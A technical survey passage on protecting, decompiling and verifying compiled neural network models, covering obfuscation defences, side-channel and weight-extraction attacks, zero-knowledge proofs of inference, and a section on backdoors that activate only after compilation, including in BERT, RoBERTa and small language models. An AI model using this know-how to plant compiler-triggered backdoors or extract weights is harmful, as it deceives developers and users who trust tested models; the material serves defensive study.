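Compilers for neural networks have no built-in protection against decompilers, so researchers have added their own. *FlatD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) rearranges the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrite the arithmetic with a tool called FLOB, described in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*.

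Two other systems protect models in TFLite, a common format for phones. An app that uses TFLite contains a model file and a library that runs it. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) disguise the weights of one operation and undo the effect in another. They also wrote DLModelExplorer, an attack that reads a model's weights while the model runs. KeyObf, the system in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, packs the weights into the library and requires a user's key.

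| Defence | Attack in the test | Recovered before | Recovered after | Running time compared with the unprotected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlatD | BTD | 100% of operator types | 38–65% | 1.3 to 2.8 times |
| FLOB | BTD | 100% of functions | 4.5% | About 40 times with a tenth of the operations rewritten, 62 times with all |
| DynaMO | DLModelExplorer | 98.8% of weights, with older obfuscation | 52.5% | 1.01 to 1.04 times, but 1.9 times in a later test |
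| KeyObf | DLModelExplorer | 100% of weights | 48.9% | 1.9 times |

All four defenses make recovery harder but not impossible. None of the four papers reports a test against NeuroDeX, although Li and colleagues accept that obfuscating the machine code could defeat their tool.

FlatD targets the nested loops that most array operations compile to, because a given operation produces nearly the same loop pattern in every model. It is a form of flattening, which cuts a function into short blocks and adds a dispatcher that uses a number to choose the next block. With ordinary flattening these numbers are readable, and BTD still recognized more than 90% of the operators. FlatD combines the numbers with a secret value that the program calculates only when it runs, and it also hides the blocks' addresses.

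FlatD leaves the weights and the connections between operations unprotected. An attacker can also run the program and watch the order in which its blocks run. Zhang and colleagues suggest making the program fail if someone modifies it for this purpose, but they did not build that protection. To save time, FlatD also skips the functions that check array sizes, and these appear to be the checks NeuroDeX reads first. Hu and colleagues cite DeFFai, a March 2026 tool that undoes control-flow flattening, but do not report testing it on FlatD.

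FLOB replaces simple arithmetic with longer expressions that give the same result. For example,

x − y = (x XOR y) − 2 · ((NOT x) AND y).

These operations work on binary digits, in which 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. XOR marks the positions where the two differ, giving 110, or 6. The last part marks the positions where only the second number has a 1, giving 010, or 2. The result is 6 − 2 · 2 = 2, the same as 5 − 3. FLOB generates much longer expressions and adds irrelevant variables.

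The method works for whole numbers, but networks mostly calculate with fractions, which a chip stores in a more complicated form. FLOB therefore converts each number to an integer more than 2,000 bits long, does the calculation and converts the result back. The outputs were identical in every test, but ResNet18, which normally takes 16 milliseconds per picture, would take about a second at FLOB's average slowdown with all operations rewritten. An owner who wanted outside help to speed up a model would lose far more speed than any compiler is likely to gain.

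Hu and colleagues say that obfuscation is meant to make reverse engineering harder, not to prevent it. At FLOB's mildest setting, three existing simplification tools solved between 36% and 65% of the individual expressions. In their code example, the program loads ordinary numbers before converting them, so an attacker who watches the memory might still be able to copy the weights. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

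ModelObfuscator, an older tool, renames a model's operations, hides its weights and adds fake operations. But the library that runs the model still needs the true weights, and an attack called DLModelExplorer intercepts them as they load. The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model. DynaMO responds to it by multiplying one operation's weights by a secret factor and a later operation's weights by the inverse, so the true weights never need to appear in memory. This is much like the rescaling of hidden units described earlier.

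The fall from 98.8% to 52.5% probably overstates the protection. Zhou and colleagues count a weight as stolen only if it is within 0.0001 of the original. As with other scrambled weights, a thief who copies both operations can use them without the true values. But the thief would still have to fix other mistakes, since the attack identified only 58% of the operations correctly.

How much DynaMO slows models down is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues measured about 1% on a phone and 4% on a workstation. The KeyObf paper, which used different models, found that they took 86% longer with DynaMO than without it.

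KeyObf starts from the same rescaling but splits the repair factor in two. If a layer needs multiplying by 4, the file might contain 0.2 and the user's encrypted credential 20. Someone who steals the file and bypasses the login still gets useless answers. But with ten secret factors, an automated search recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy in all three trials, using 100 labelled pictures and up to 2,000 guesses. The search failed in every trial with 44 factors or more, though the paper includes no trials with more guesses.

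A paying customer is a greater threat to KeyObf than a thief without a key. The customer's device has to decrypt the factors to run the model, and every customer's copy uses the same ones. A customer who reads them from the device's memory could unlock everybody's copy. The paper leaves protecting the factors on the device to future work.

### Does tuning hide a model from side-channel attacks?

Compilation may offer some protection against an attacker who doesn't have the file but can observe the hardware while the model runs. The DeepSniffer attack, for example, infers a model's sequence of operations from a graphics processor's memory activity, using patterns learned from standard libraries. A compiler that tunes a model by timed trials produces different code, and therefore different patterns.

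Mindgard's *Compilation as defense* summarizes an experiment in which the security company's researchers tuned four models with TVM and then attacked them with DeepSniffer. After 500 trials, the attack's accuracy score fell from 0.222 to 0.126 for the image model YoloV4, a drop of 43%, and from 0.168 to 0.101 for DenseNet121. The language model RoBERTa didn't follow this trend. A perfect score is 1, so the attack was already inaccurate before tuning. The tuning took about 83 hours of graphics-processor time in total, although an owner who wants a faster model would use much of that time anyway.

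Mindgard updated the page in December 2025, but the research dates from 2023, and newer evidence suggests the opposite. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed specifically for compiled models on ordinary processors. The attacking program repeatedly fills the processor's cache with its own data, lets the model run and checks which data the model has pushed out. The attack then splits this record into layers and infers each layer's type and settings.

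The attack was highly accurate even when the attacker could observe only the last-level cache, which is the more realistic case. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, explains that optimization weakens older cache attacks but creates new regular patterns.

DeepCache suggests that tuning mainly defeats attackers who trained on untuned code, though it doesn't directly refute Mindgard's result because the two experiments used different hardware. Mindgard proposes recompiling models from time to time so that attackers have to retrain, but reports no test of this.

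### Which deployments are at risk

Decompilation threatens files that leave the owner's control, such as those in phone apps, cars and machines at customers' sites. Li and colleagues cite a study of mobile apps which found that 41% of those using machine learning left their models unprotected. Researchers could still extract 66% of the models in the apps that did use protection.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that an attacker who extracts a model from one device can use it to design misleading inputs that also work on every other device running the same model. For example, extracting the model from one dismantled car could expose a car maker's whole fleet to such attacks.

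The compilation service's staff could also decompile a published app to see which pieces were decoys, or to recover the weights that the owner had replaced with placeholders. Decoys and placeholders may therefore protect a downloadable app's model only until the app is released.

A file that stays in the owner's data centre is much safer, because outsiders have nothing to decompile. They can only query the model or, if they share its hardware, try a side-channel attack. If the owner rents the servers, the host could still copy the file from memory, unless the model runs in an enclave that withstands physical attacks by the host.

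## Checking that the compiled model is still the same model

An owner who gets a compiled file back needs to know whether it still behaves like the model they sent. Proteus assumes that it does, and an enclave's attestation only identifies the compiler that produced the file. The file may differ from the original because of a compiler bug or tampering. It will almost certainly differ a little because the compiler changed how the chip rounds numbers, so the owner first has to decide how much difference to accept.

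### Three degrees of equivalence

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines three degrees of equivalence for models that sort inputs into classes. For an input x, such a model, M, gives every class a score, and its decision, written argmax M(x), is the class with the highest score. C is the compiled version of M.

| Degree | Condition | Inputs covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
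| Identical outputs | M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
| Identical decisions | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | Every possible input |
| Identical decisions in tests | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | A finite set of test inputs |

Rounding makes identical outputs nearly impossible. A chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a chip that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven digits but has the same problem. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 is 16,777,216 if the chip adds from left to right, and 16,777,218 if it adds the ones first.

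Compilers reorder sums like this to use a chip more efficiently, and folding also changes the arithmetic. In an example from Chen and colleagues, TVM replaced (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but a computer using 64-bit numbers calculates 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998.

Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's own compiler, for an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. They ran 100 test images through each version. The outputs differed from the original model's in all 18 combinations, but none of the decisions changed. The largest difference in each combination was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶.

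Nobody can check a model's decisions on every input, because even the toy model's small pictures have 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits. Owners can only check decisions on test inputs, and the result depends on how many they try. A compiled model that changes 3% of decisions would still have about a 5% chance of passing a test with 100 random images. When Chen and colleagues later used full test sets, compiling ordinary, untampered models changed up to six decisions in 10,000, few enough that a small test would usually miss them.

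If compilation moves no score by more than δ, it can change a decision only when the two highest original scores are within 2δ of each other. With a δ of 10⁻⁶, a picture that scores 0.60 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" will still be labeled "cat", but one that scores 0.4500001 and 0.4500000 could switch to "dog". An owner can use this gap to find the test inputs most at risk. But the owner knows δ only for the inputs they have measured, and an attacker may design an input whose scores move by more.

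Small changes matter more in a language model because it generates its answer one token at a time. If compilation changed one token in 10,000, about one in ten 1,000-token answers would contain a change. Everything after the changed token could then be different too, though the new answer wouldn't necessarily be worse.

Quantization is a separate case because it changes the weights by much more than rounding changes a sum. With the increment of 0.01 used earlier, a weight can change by up to 0.005. An owner who asks for quantization has to expect the compiled model to make some different decisions, and check whether its accuracy is still acceptable.

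### A compiler that adds hidden behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. ImpNet, an attack that Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2022, adds a backdoor during compilation. The original model doesn't contain the backdoor, so inspecting that model or its training data doesn't reveal it.

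A dishonest compilation service could do the same, and ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit value, an owner testing a billion values per second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

Withholding the weights doesn't prevent the service from adding code that detects a trigger and replaces the model's answer, because such code can work without them. Decoys make this harder, because the service doesn't know which pieces are real or how they connect. It could still tamper with any piece that appears to receive the input or produce the final scores.

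### A model that changes when an honest compiler compiles it

Chen and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also appear when nobody has tampered with the compiler. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads the model, finds nothing wrong in testing and compiles it for an app, which activates the backdoor. The risk applies to any owner who builds on someone else's model.

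The attacker adjusts the model so that, when the trigger is present, a tiny rounding difference makes certain neurons activate in the compiled model but not in the original. Later layers of the compiled model turn this activation into the answer the attacker wants. The trigger has no effect in the original model.

Chen and colleagues prepared six image classifiers this way for each of the three compilers on both kinds of chip. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer. The last three columns give the lowest result across the six set-ups.

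| Model and number of classes | Success before compilation | Success after compilation | Accuracy of a clean compiled model | Accuracy of the attacker's compiled model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNet, 10 | 10–11% | 100% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| VGG16, 10 | 10% | 100% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| ResNet18, 100 | 1–1.5% | 99.99% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19, 100 | 1% | 99.94% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet34, 200 | 0.6–1.9% | 99.88% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
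| ResNeXt29, 200 | 0.6–1.1% | 96.64% | 65.7% | 63.5% |

The success rates before compilation are close to chance. The paper's summary rounds the rate after compilation to 100%. The attacker's models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a developer with only the attacker's version would have no reason to notice.

Four backdoor detectors also found nothing suspicious before compilation, although they scored a model with a conventional backdoor clearly differently. Chen and colleagues did not run the detectors on the compiled models. That would be harder, because some detectors need gradients, and compiled files usually lack the functions for calculating them. Gradients show how the output responds to small changes.

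The attack also worked with Nvidia's TensorRT and on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* that a similar attack on newer language models with 1 to 3 billion weights succeeded about 90% of the time on average with PyTorch's default compiler.

Training the model a little more on clean data weakens the backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. In three of the image models, this reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

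### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of which they had altered, and found them in 31. They adjusted ordinary pictures until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the decision. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values and kept the smallest pattern that still changed the decision at least 80% of the time.

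This shows that compilation can repeatably change decisions in popular models, even if nobody planned it. It doesn't show that 31% of popular models are unsafe to compile, because the search was specifically for pictures the model could barely classify, and the resulting triggers are large patterns unlikely to occur in a normal photograph. When the two scores are nearly tied, the compiled model's choice may also be as good as the original's. The rate of up to six changed decisions in 10,000 is a better guide to ordinary use, though it comes from smaller models.

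The other 69 models may still have triggers that the search missed. Natural triggers matter most when an attacker controls the input and benefits from changing the model's decision, for example by getting a banned picture past a filter.

### Testing the file and its pieces

The simplest check is to run the original and the compiled model on the same inputs. If they make the same decision on all n randomly chosen inputs, the owner can be 95% confident that their decisions differ on less than about 3/n of inputs of that kind, or 0.03% when n is 10,000. This bound doesn't rule out triggers, because an attacker chooses triggers that are very unlikely to be drawn at random.

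The owner should run these tests on their own device, because a dishonest service could test a clean version and send the owner a different file. Safety tests and backdoor scans should cover the compiled model as well as the original, since the attack by Chen and colleagues relies on the developer testing only before compilation.

An owner who uses Proteus gets the model back in pieces and can compare each piece with its original before joining them. The owner can test a piece from the middle of the model by feeding random arrays directly into it, including values that real pictures rarely produce there. If the outputs of a piece and its original differ too much, the owner knows which piece has the problem.

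But the whole model can fail even if every piece passes its own test. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the early layers of the compiled model differ from the original only by normal rounding, and the later layers behave normally if they receive the same array as in the original. The backdoor appears when the later layers receive the slightly different output of the compiled early layers. The owner therefore has to test the whole model too, and even then will see the backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger.

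### Rebuilding elsewhere

The owner could try a reproducible build, in which someone else compiles the same model and the owner compares the two files. If the files are identical, either the original service did not tamper with its file or both builds contain the same tampering. Ron and Monperrus (2026) note in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* that this check requires access to all the build tools and about as much computing power as the original build.

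If the compiler tunes by timed trials, the service could supply a record of the choices it made, so the second build can skip the trials. The record doesn't help if the compiler is secret. Sending the model to another service also gives a second company the chance to copy it.

Matching files don't rule out the attack that uses an honest compiler, because every faithful build of the attacker's model would contain the same backdoor, though a different compiler may not activate it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues prepared a model specifically for PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card. The trigger worked 99.79% of the time with that set-up but about 11% of the time with the other five, which is roughly chance for ten classes.

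An owner could therefore run two versions of the model, compiled by different compilers, side by side and look into any disagreement. This can catch a trigger that no test contained, because the two versions disagree when an attacker uses it. But some attacks carry over between compilers. A VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU gave the attacker's answer every time in all the set-ups, so two compiled versions would have agreed on the wrong answer.

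The uncompiled original is a better reference, and the owner already has it. Wang and colleagues recommend using the configuration that passed testing to check the optimized one. Running the slower original on every input would cancel the speed gained by compiling, but an owner could run it on a random sample or for decisions with serious consequences. Comparing the two models can't expose a backdoor that was already active before compilation.

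### Proving that changes to the graph are correct

An owner can try to prove that the rules behind a compiler's changes preserve the calculation, instead of testing the changes on examples. *TensorRight* (Arora, 2025) automatically proves such rules for arrays with any number of dimensions and any sizes. Because there are infinitely many possible arrays, it first proves that a rule that holds up to a certain number of dimensions also holds for any number. It then checks only the cases up to that limit.

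A compiler can also apply a correct rule in the wrong place. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that addresses this by comparing the graphs before and after a change. Scalify was designed mainly for models split across several chips, but its method also suits other graph changes.

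Scalify uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Suppose the original graph calculates (x + 3) − 1 and the new one calculates x + 2. The rule (a + b) − c = a + (b − c) puts x + (3 − 1) in the same group as the original expression. Calculating 3 − 1 adds x + 2 to the group. Both graphs' outputs are now in the same group, which proves that the graphs are equivalent.

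Large models would make the e-graph enormous, so Scalify checks them layer by layer and reuses results for layers with the same structure. It checked Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found 17 of 19 known bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues had reproduced, and five new ones in Amazon's software. If its rules are sound, Scalify shouldn't approve a wrong graph, though it may fail to verify a correct one.

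*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) describes Emerge, which compares two separately written versions of a model. Emerge runs both and looks for arrays with matching values, then works out rules that would explain the matches. It proves the simpler rules with Z3, the constraint solver that Proteus uses to create decoys. For fused operations whose inner workings it can't read, it only tests the rules on random inputs.

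Emerge took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems. In one, the software ignored a setting that controls how GPT-2 scales its attention scores, but only when a user chose certain faster versions of attention. Such a mistake doesn't crash the program, so it may go unnoticed for a long time. Most owners probably encounter bugs like this more often than deliberate backdoors.

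None of these tools would stop the attack by Chen and colleagues. The rule in the Scalify example is true for exact numbers, but applying it on a real chip is one of the changes that cause rounding differences. Zulkifli and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their check and still have numerical errors. By default, Emerge treats two values as matching if they differ by no more than about 0.01, which is at least 10,000 times the differences that Chen and colleagues measured. A much stricter limit would reject correct models.

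Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an earlier tool that checks compiler changes for logic errors. They propose that future tools also prove limits on the size of rounding differences. If such a tool could prove a limit δ for a given input, the owner would know that a decision with a gap of more than 2δ was safe.

These tools also compare graphs, but a compilation service normally returns machine code. The service could return the optimized graph too, but the owner would still have to trust the step from graph to code. The owner can run the checks privately, so they don't expose the model. An owner who uses placeholder weights can check most graph changes before adding the real weights.

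### Proving that the agreed compiler ran

Attestable Builds uses an enclave to certify which compiler produced a file, but users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Ron and Monperrus replace the enclave with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it followed every instruction correctly.

The two sides first agree on a compiler and identify it by a hash. Whoever compiles the program runs that compiler in the virtual machine, which records every instruction and memory access. The machine turns this record into a system of equations that has a solution only if the run was correct, and proves that a solution exists. The resulting receipt contains the proof, the compiled output, and a hash of the source code. Anyone with the source code and the compiler's hash can check the receipt without compiling the program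 again.

Ron and Monperrus tested this on 252 C programs, of which 200 were randomly generated and 52 were files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. Every proof passed verification. Verification failed, as it should, when they used a different compiler, changed the source code, changed the output or reused an old receipt.

| 200 random programs | Median | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
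| Size of source code | 2.4 KB | 83 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.067 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s | 979 s |
| Verification | 50 s | 69 s |
| Size of receipt | 2.8 MB | 114 MB |

The median program took about 8,600 times as long to compile with a proof as without one. Verification took about 49 seconds for the library files, much less time than creating the proof but thousands of times longer than recompiling the program. For programs this small, the method makes sense only if the person checking can't run the compiler or reproduce its result.

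A valid proof shows that the agreed compiler turned a particular source into a particular output, but not that the output does the same thing as the source. If the compiler has a bug, the virtual machine will still produce a valid proof. The backdoors that Chen and colleagues created appear when official compilers work as intended, so a file with such a backdoor could also come with a valid proof.

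Ron and Monperrus contrast their method with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that it translates programs correctly. That proof doesn't show that CompCert produced a given file. Running a verified compiler in the virtual machine would guarantee both that the translation is correct and that the compiler produced the file, but developers of such a compiler for neural networks would also have to decide how much rounding difference counts as correct.

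The method doesn't hide the model from the compilation service either, because the service has to read the model to compile it and create the proof. Ron and Monperrus assume that the person checking has access to the source code, compiler and output, and say their system doesn't need the zero-knowledge property. To use the system with an auditor who isn't allowed to see the model, an owner would have to turn that property on and replace the ordinary hash with a commitment. Such a proof would be about where the compiled file came from, and proving claims about the model's outputs is a separate problem.

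The prototype is also far from handling a full model compiler. Ron and Monperrus used ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, and chose library files it could handle. It produces assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions that other tools must still turn into a working program. Production model compilers often rely on LLVM, a general compiler framework with millions of lines of code. In the Proteus tests, Hidet took 6 seconds on average to optimize a model. If proving took 8,600 times as long, it would take about 14 hours. This is only a rough estimate because the two compilers do very different work.

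Memory would be another limit. The prototype simulates a 32-bit processor, which can address at most 4 GB, but a model with seven billion 8-bit weights needs 7 GB for the weights alone. Compiling without the weights and adding them later would avoid the problem.

The virtual machine can't run timed trials on a graphics processor or a phone, so the service could tune the settings outside it, pass them to the compiler as an input, and prove only the final compilation. The proof wouldn't show that the service chose the fastest settings, but the owner can measure the finished file's speed without cryptography.

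## Proving facts about a secret model with zero-knowledge proofs

An owner can test a compiled model against the original because they have both. A customer or regulator usually has neither, and has to trust the owner about which model produced an answer or how well the model did in a test. With zero-knowledge proofs, the owner can publish a commitment to the weights and later prove that a particular answer or test score came from the committed model, or that a particular training run produced it, without revealing the weights.

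*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early version of the whole procedure. The owner commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. A user can then propose a calculation on the secret data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted pictures, and the owner publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. ZkAudit hides the data and the weights but reveals the architecture.

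### Turning a layer into equations

Proofs about neural networks generally follow these steps:

1. The owner rounds the weights to integers and publishes a commitment to them.
2. A compiler translates each layer into equations that hold only if the layer's output is correct.
3. The owner runs the rounded model on an input, records every intermediate value and creates a proof that these secret values satisfy the equations.
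4. The auditor checks the proof against the input, the output, the commitment and the equations.

For example, take a unit with weights 0.5 and −0.3 that replaces a negative result with zero. For the inputs 0.7 and 0.2, its exact output is 0.35 − 0.06 = 0.29. Multiplying everything by 10 turns the weights into 5 and −3 and the inputs into 7 and 2. The unit then calculates

a = 7w₁ + 2w₂ = 35 − 6 = 29.

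This is 100 times the true value, because both the weights and the inputs were multiplied by 10. To return to the original scale of 10, the unit divides by 10 and rounds, which gives b = 3, representing 0.3.

Proof systems can add and multiply directly, but not round. For positive numbers, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore express a rounded division of a by c as

2a + c = 2c · b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

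With a = 29 and c = 10, this becomes 68 = 20b + r. The only solution is b = 3 and r = 8. Claiming b = 4 would require r = −12, and claiming b = 2 would require r = 28, both of which are out of range. The last step, replacing a negative result with zero, becomes

y(y − b) = 0, where y ≥ 0 and y ≥ b.

The equation forces the output y to be either 0 or b, and the two conditions select the larger. Here, y = 3.

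The auditor sees the inputs 7 and 2 and the output 3, which many weights would fit. Weights of 4 and 0, for instance, give a = 28 and the same output. So the owner also has to prove that w₁ and w₂ are the numbers in the commitment.

The equations must also limit the size of the numbers. Proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so a sum that grows too large wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the prime were 101, weights of 10 and 30 would give 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 29. An output of 3 would then pass the check, although the correct output is 13. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for language models that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A prime this small makes the arithmetic fast, but Solberg had to add limits to every equation to prevent wrapping.

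### Checking billions of equations at once

A language model needs billions of these equations, too many for an auditor to check individually. Most systems for large models use a protocol called sumcheck. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). Sumcheck suits neural networks because every entry of a matrix product is a sum.

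Suppose the owner claims that four secret numbers, 2, 5, 1 and 4, add up to 12. The formula f(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y gives these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

In the first round, the owner adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the auditor the result, 7 − 2x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 7 and 5, which add up to 12 as claimed. The auditor picks a random x, say 3, where the expression equals 1.

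In the second round, the owner sends f(3, y) = −1 + 3y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −1 and 2, which add up to 1, as they should. The auditor picks a random y, say 10, for which the expression gives 29. The only remaining check is that f(3, 10) is 29, which the owner proves by opening the commitment at that point.

An owner who claimed a total of 13 would have to send a false expression in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false expression will almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The owner then has to send another false expression to match that value, and the final value contradicts the commitment.

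In practice, a hash of the earlier messages supplies the random choices, so the owner can send the whole proof as one file. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the system uses a table of all valid input-output pairs. The owner proves that every pair the model used is in the table.

Sumcheck alone doesn't keep the numbers secret, because every message reveals something about them. Zero-knowledge systems hide the messages behind random masks. Sable does not do this yet, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. For now, Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

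### Compiling for a proof instead of a chip

Translating a model into equations is also a form of compilation. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) takes an ONNX graph, reorders and combines its layers, and translates them into small cryptographic operations called basic blocks. It supports 61 kinds of layer, enough for every model in a standard benchmark for small devices. Its compiler and translator make proving up to 4.8 times faster.

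A chip compiler is designed to reduce calculation and memory traffic, while a compiler like ZKTorch is designed to reduce the work of proving, which can require different optimizations. On many chips, an extra binary digit of precision adds no time if it fits in the same number format, but in ZkAudit it nearly doubles the proving time because the lookup tables double in size. Proving one training step on one picture took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2¹² and 328 seconds with 2¹⁵. Verification took about 10 milliseconds in both cases.

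An outside service could do much of this translation from the graph alone. But whoever creates the proofs needs the weights and all the intermediate values in readable form, so outsourcing the proofs would create the same confidentiality problem as outsourcing compilation.

### What the proofs cost

Proving that an answer came from a particular large language model has recently become practical in some cases. According to the ZKTorch paper, a general-purpose system could take hundreds of hours to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. In 2024, zkLLM, a system designed for language models, needed 803 seconds to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights on an input of 2,048 tokens.

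In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 graphics processor handles about 110 tokens per second.

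That speed comes from processing 24 requests together, which takes 223 seconds, so a customer may have to wait several minutes for a proof. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. The owner also has to commit to the model, which takes another 39 minutes and must be repeated after about 16 million requests.

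An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Another competitor, the company Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

Sable proves a complete reply, including the random choice of tokens and the decision to stop. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents.

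Both systems still need far more computing power than running the model does. Sable's proofs for this model take 41 to 50 times as long as running it. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary software does for the same text, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Xia and colleagues give several reasons, including that proofs use exact integer arithmetic, while AI chips are designed for fast, imprecise multiplication. The owner also has to commit to every intermediate value, and together these values can take up much more memory than the weights.

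Proofs take more computation for longer inputs, and they can be slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, took about 526 seconds on an ordinary processor with an input of only 16 tokens.

Proofs of training take much more computation because they have to cover every training step. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves the fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. Nobody could prove the training of a large language model from scratch at that rate.

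A customer may care more about how good a model is than about how the owner trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes proving only the finished model's score. The owner and the auditor agree on the architecture and on how to calculate the score, and the owner commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The owner then runs the model on them and proves the resulting score.

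The score can measure how well the model predicts text, how differently it treats two groups, or how often it refuses harmful requests. It can also be the model's error on a single document, where an unusually low error suggests that the model memorized the document in training.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights on a test of 512 tokens. A model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds. They measured each kind of operation separately on artificial data and added up the times, so a complete proof may take longer.

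| System and model | What the owner proves | Proving time | Proof size | Verification | Hides the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZkAudit, MobileNet v2 | One training step on one picture | 47.5–328 s | 9 kB | About 10 ms | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | A score on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One token for each of 24 requests | 223 s for all 24 | 19 MB each | 17–21 s each | Yes |
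| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | A reply, with 4,096 tokens in total | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |

The security of these systems also depends on their software. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match.

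### Hiding the architecture too

ZkAudit, zkLLMPoT and FlashProve all reveal the model's architecture, because the auditor has to know which equations the secret values should satisfy. An owner who used decoys to hide the architecture from the compilation service would have to reveal it to anyone who checks one of these proofs.

Alternatively, the owner can commit to the architecture as well and prove that the secret values satisfy the secret equations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, independent of Anthropic's. The owner publishes one commitment that covers the weights, the graph, the number formats and any hidden instructions to the model. Each proof uses the committed description without revealing it to the auditor, who sees only upper limits on the model's size. The paper also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on any secret.

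The current version does not fully achieve this. It still reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models, and Song leaves the problem of hiding a model's architecture type for later work.

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, like the one researchers have tested on a small C compiler, could also run a general program for executing neural networks, with the graph as one of its secret inputs. The auditor would learn little more than a limit on the running time, but proving every instruction of such a program would be far slower than using equations written for one model.

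### The customer gets answers from a different calculation

A proof covers the rounded model, but customers normally get their answers from a compiled file that uses floating-point numbers. Unlike the integers in the proof, these are rounded after every operation, which causes differences large enough to affect the replies. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from ordinary software with the rounded model's preferred tokens and found that none matched at every position.

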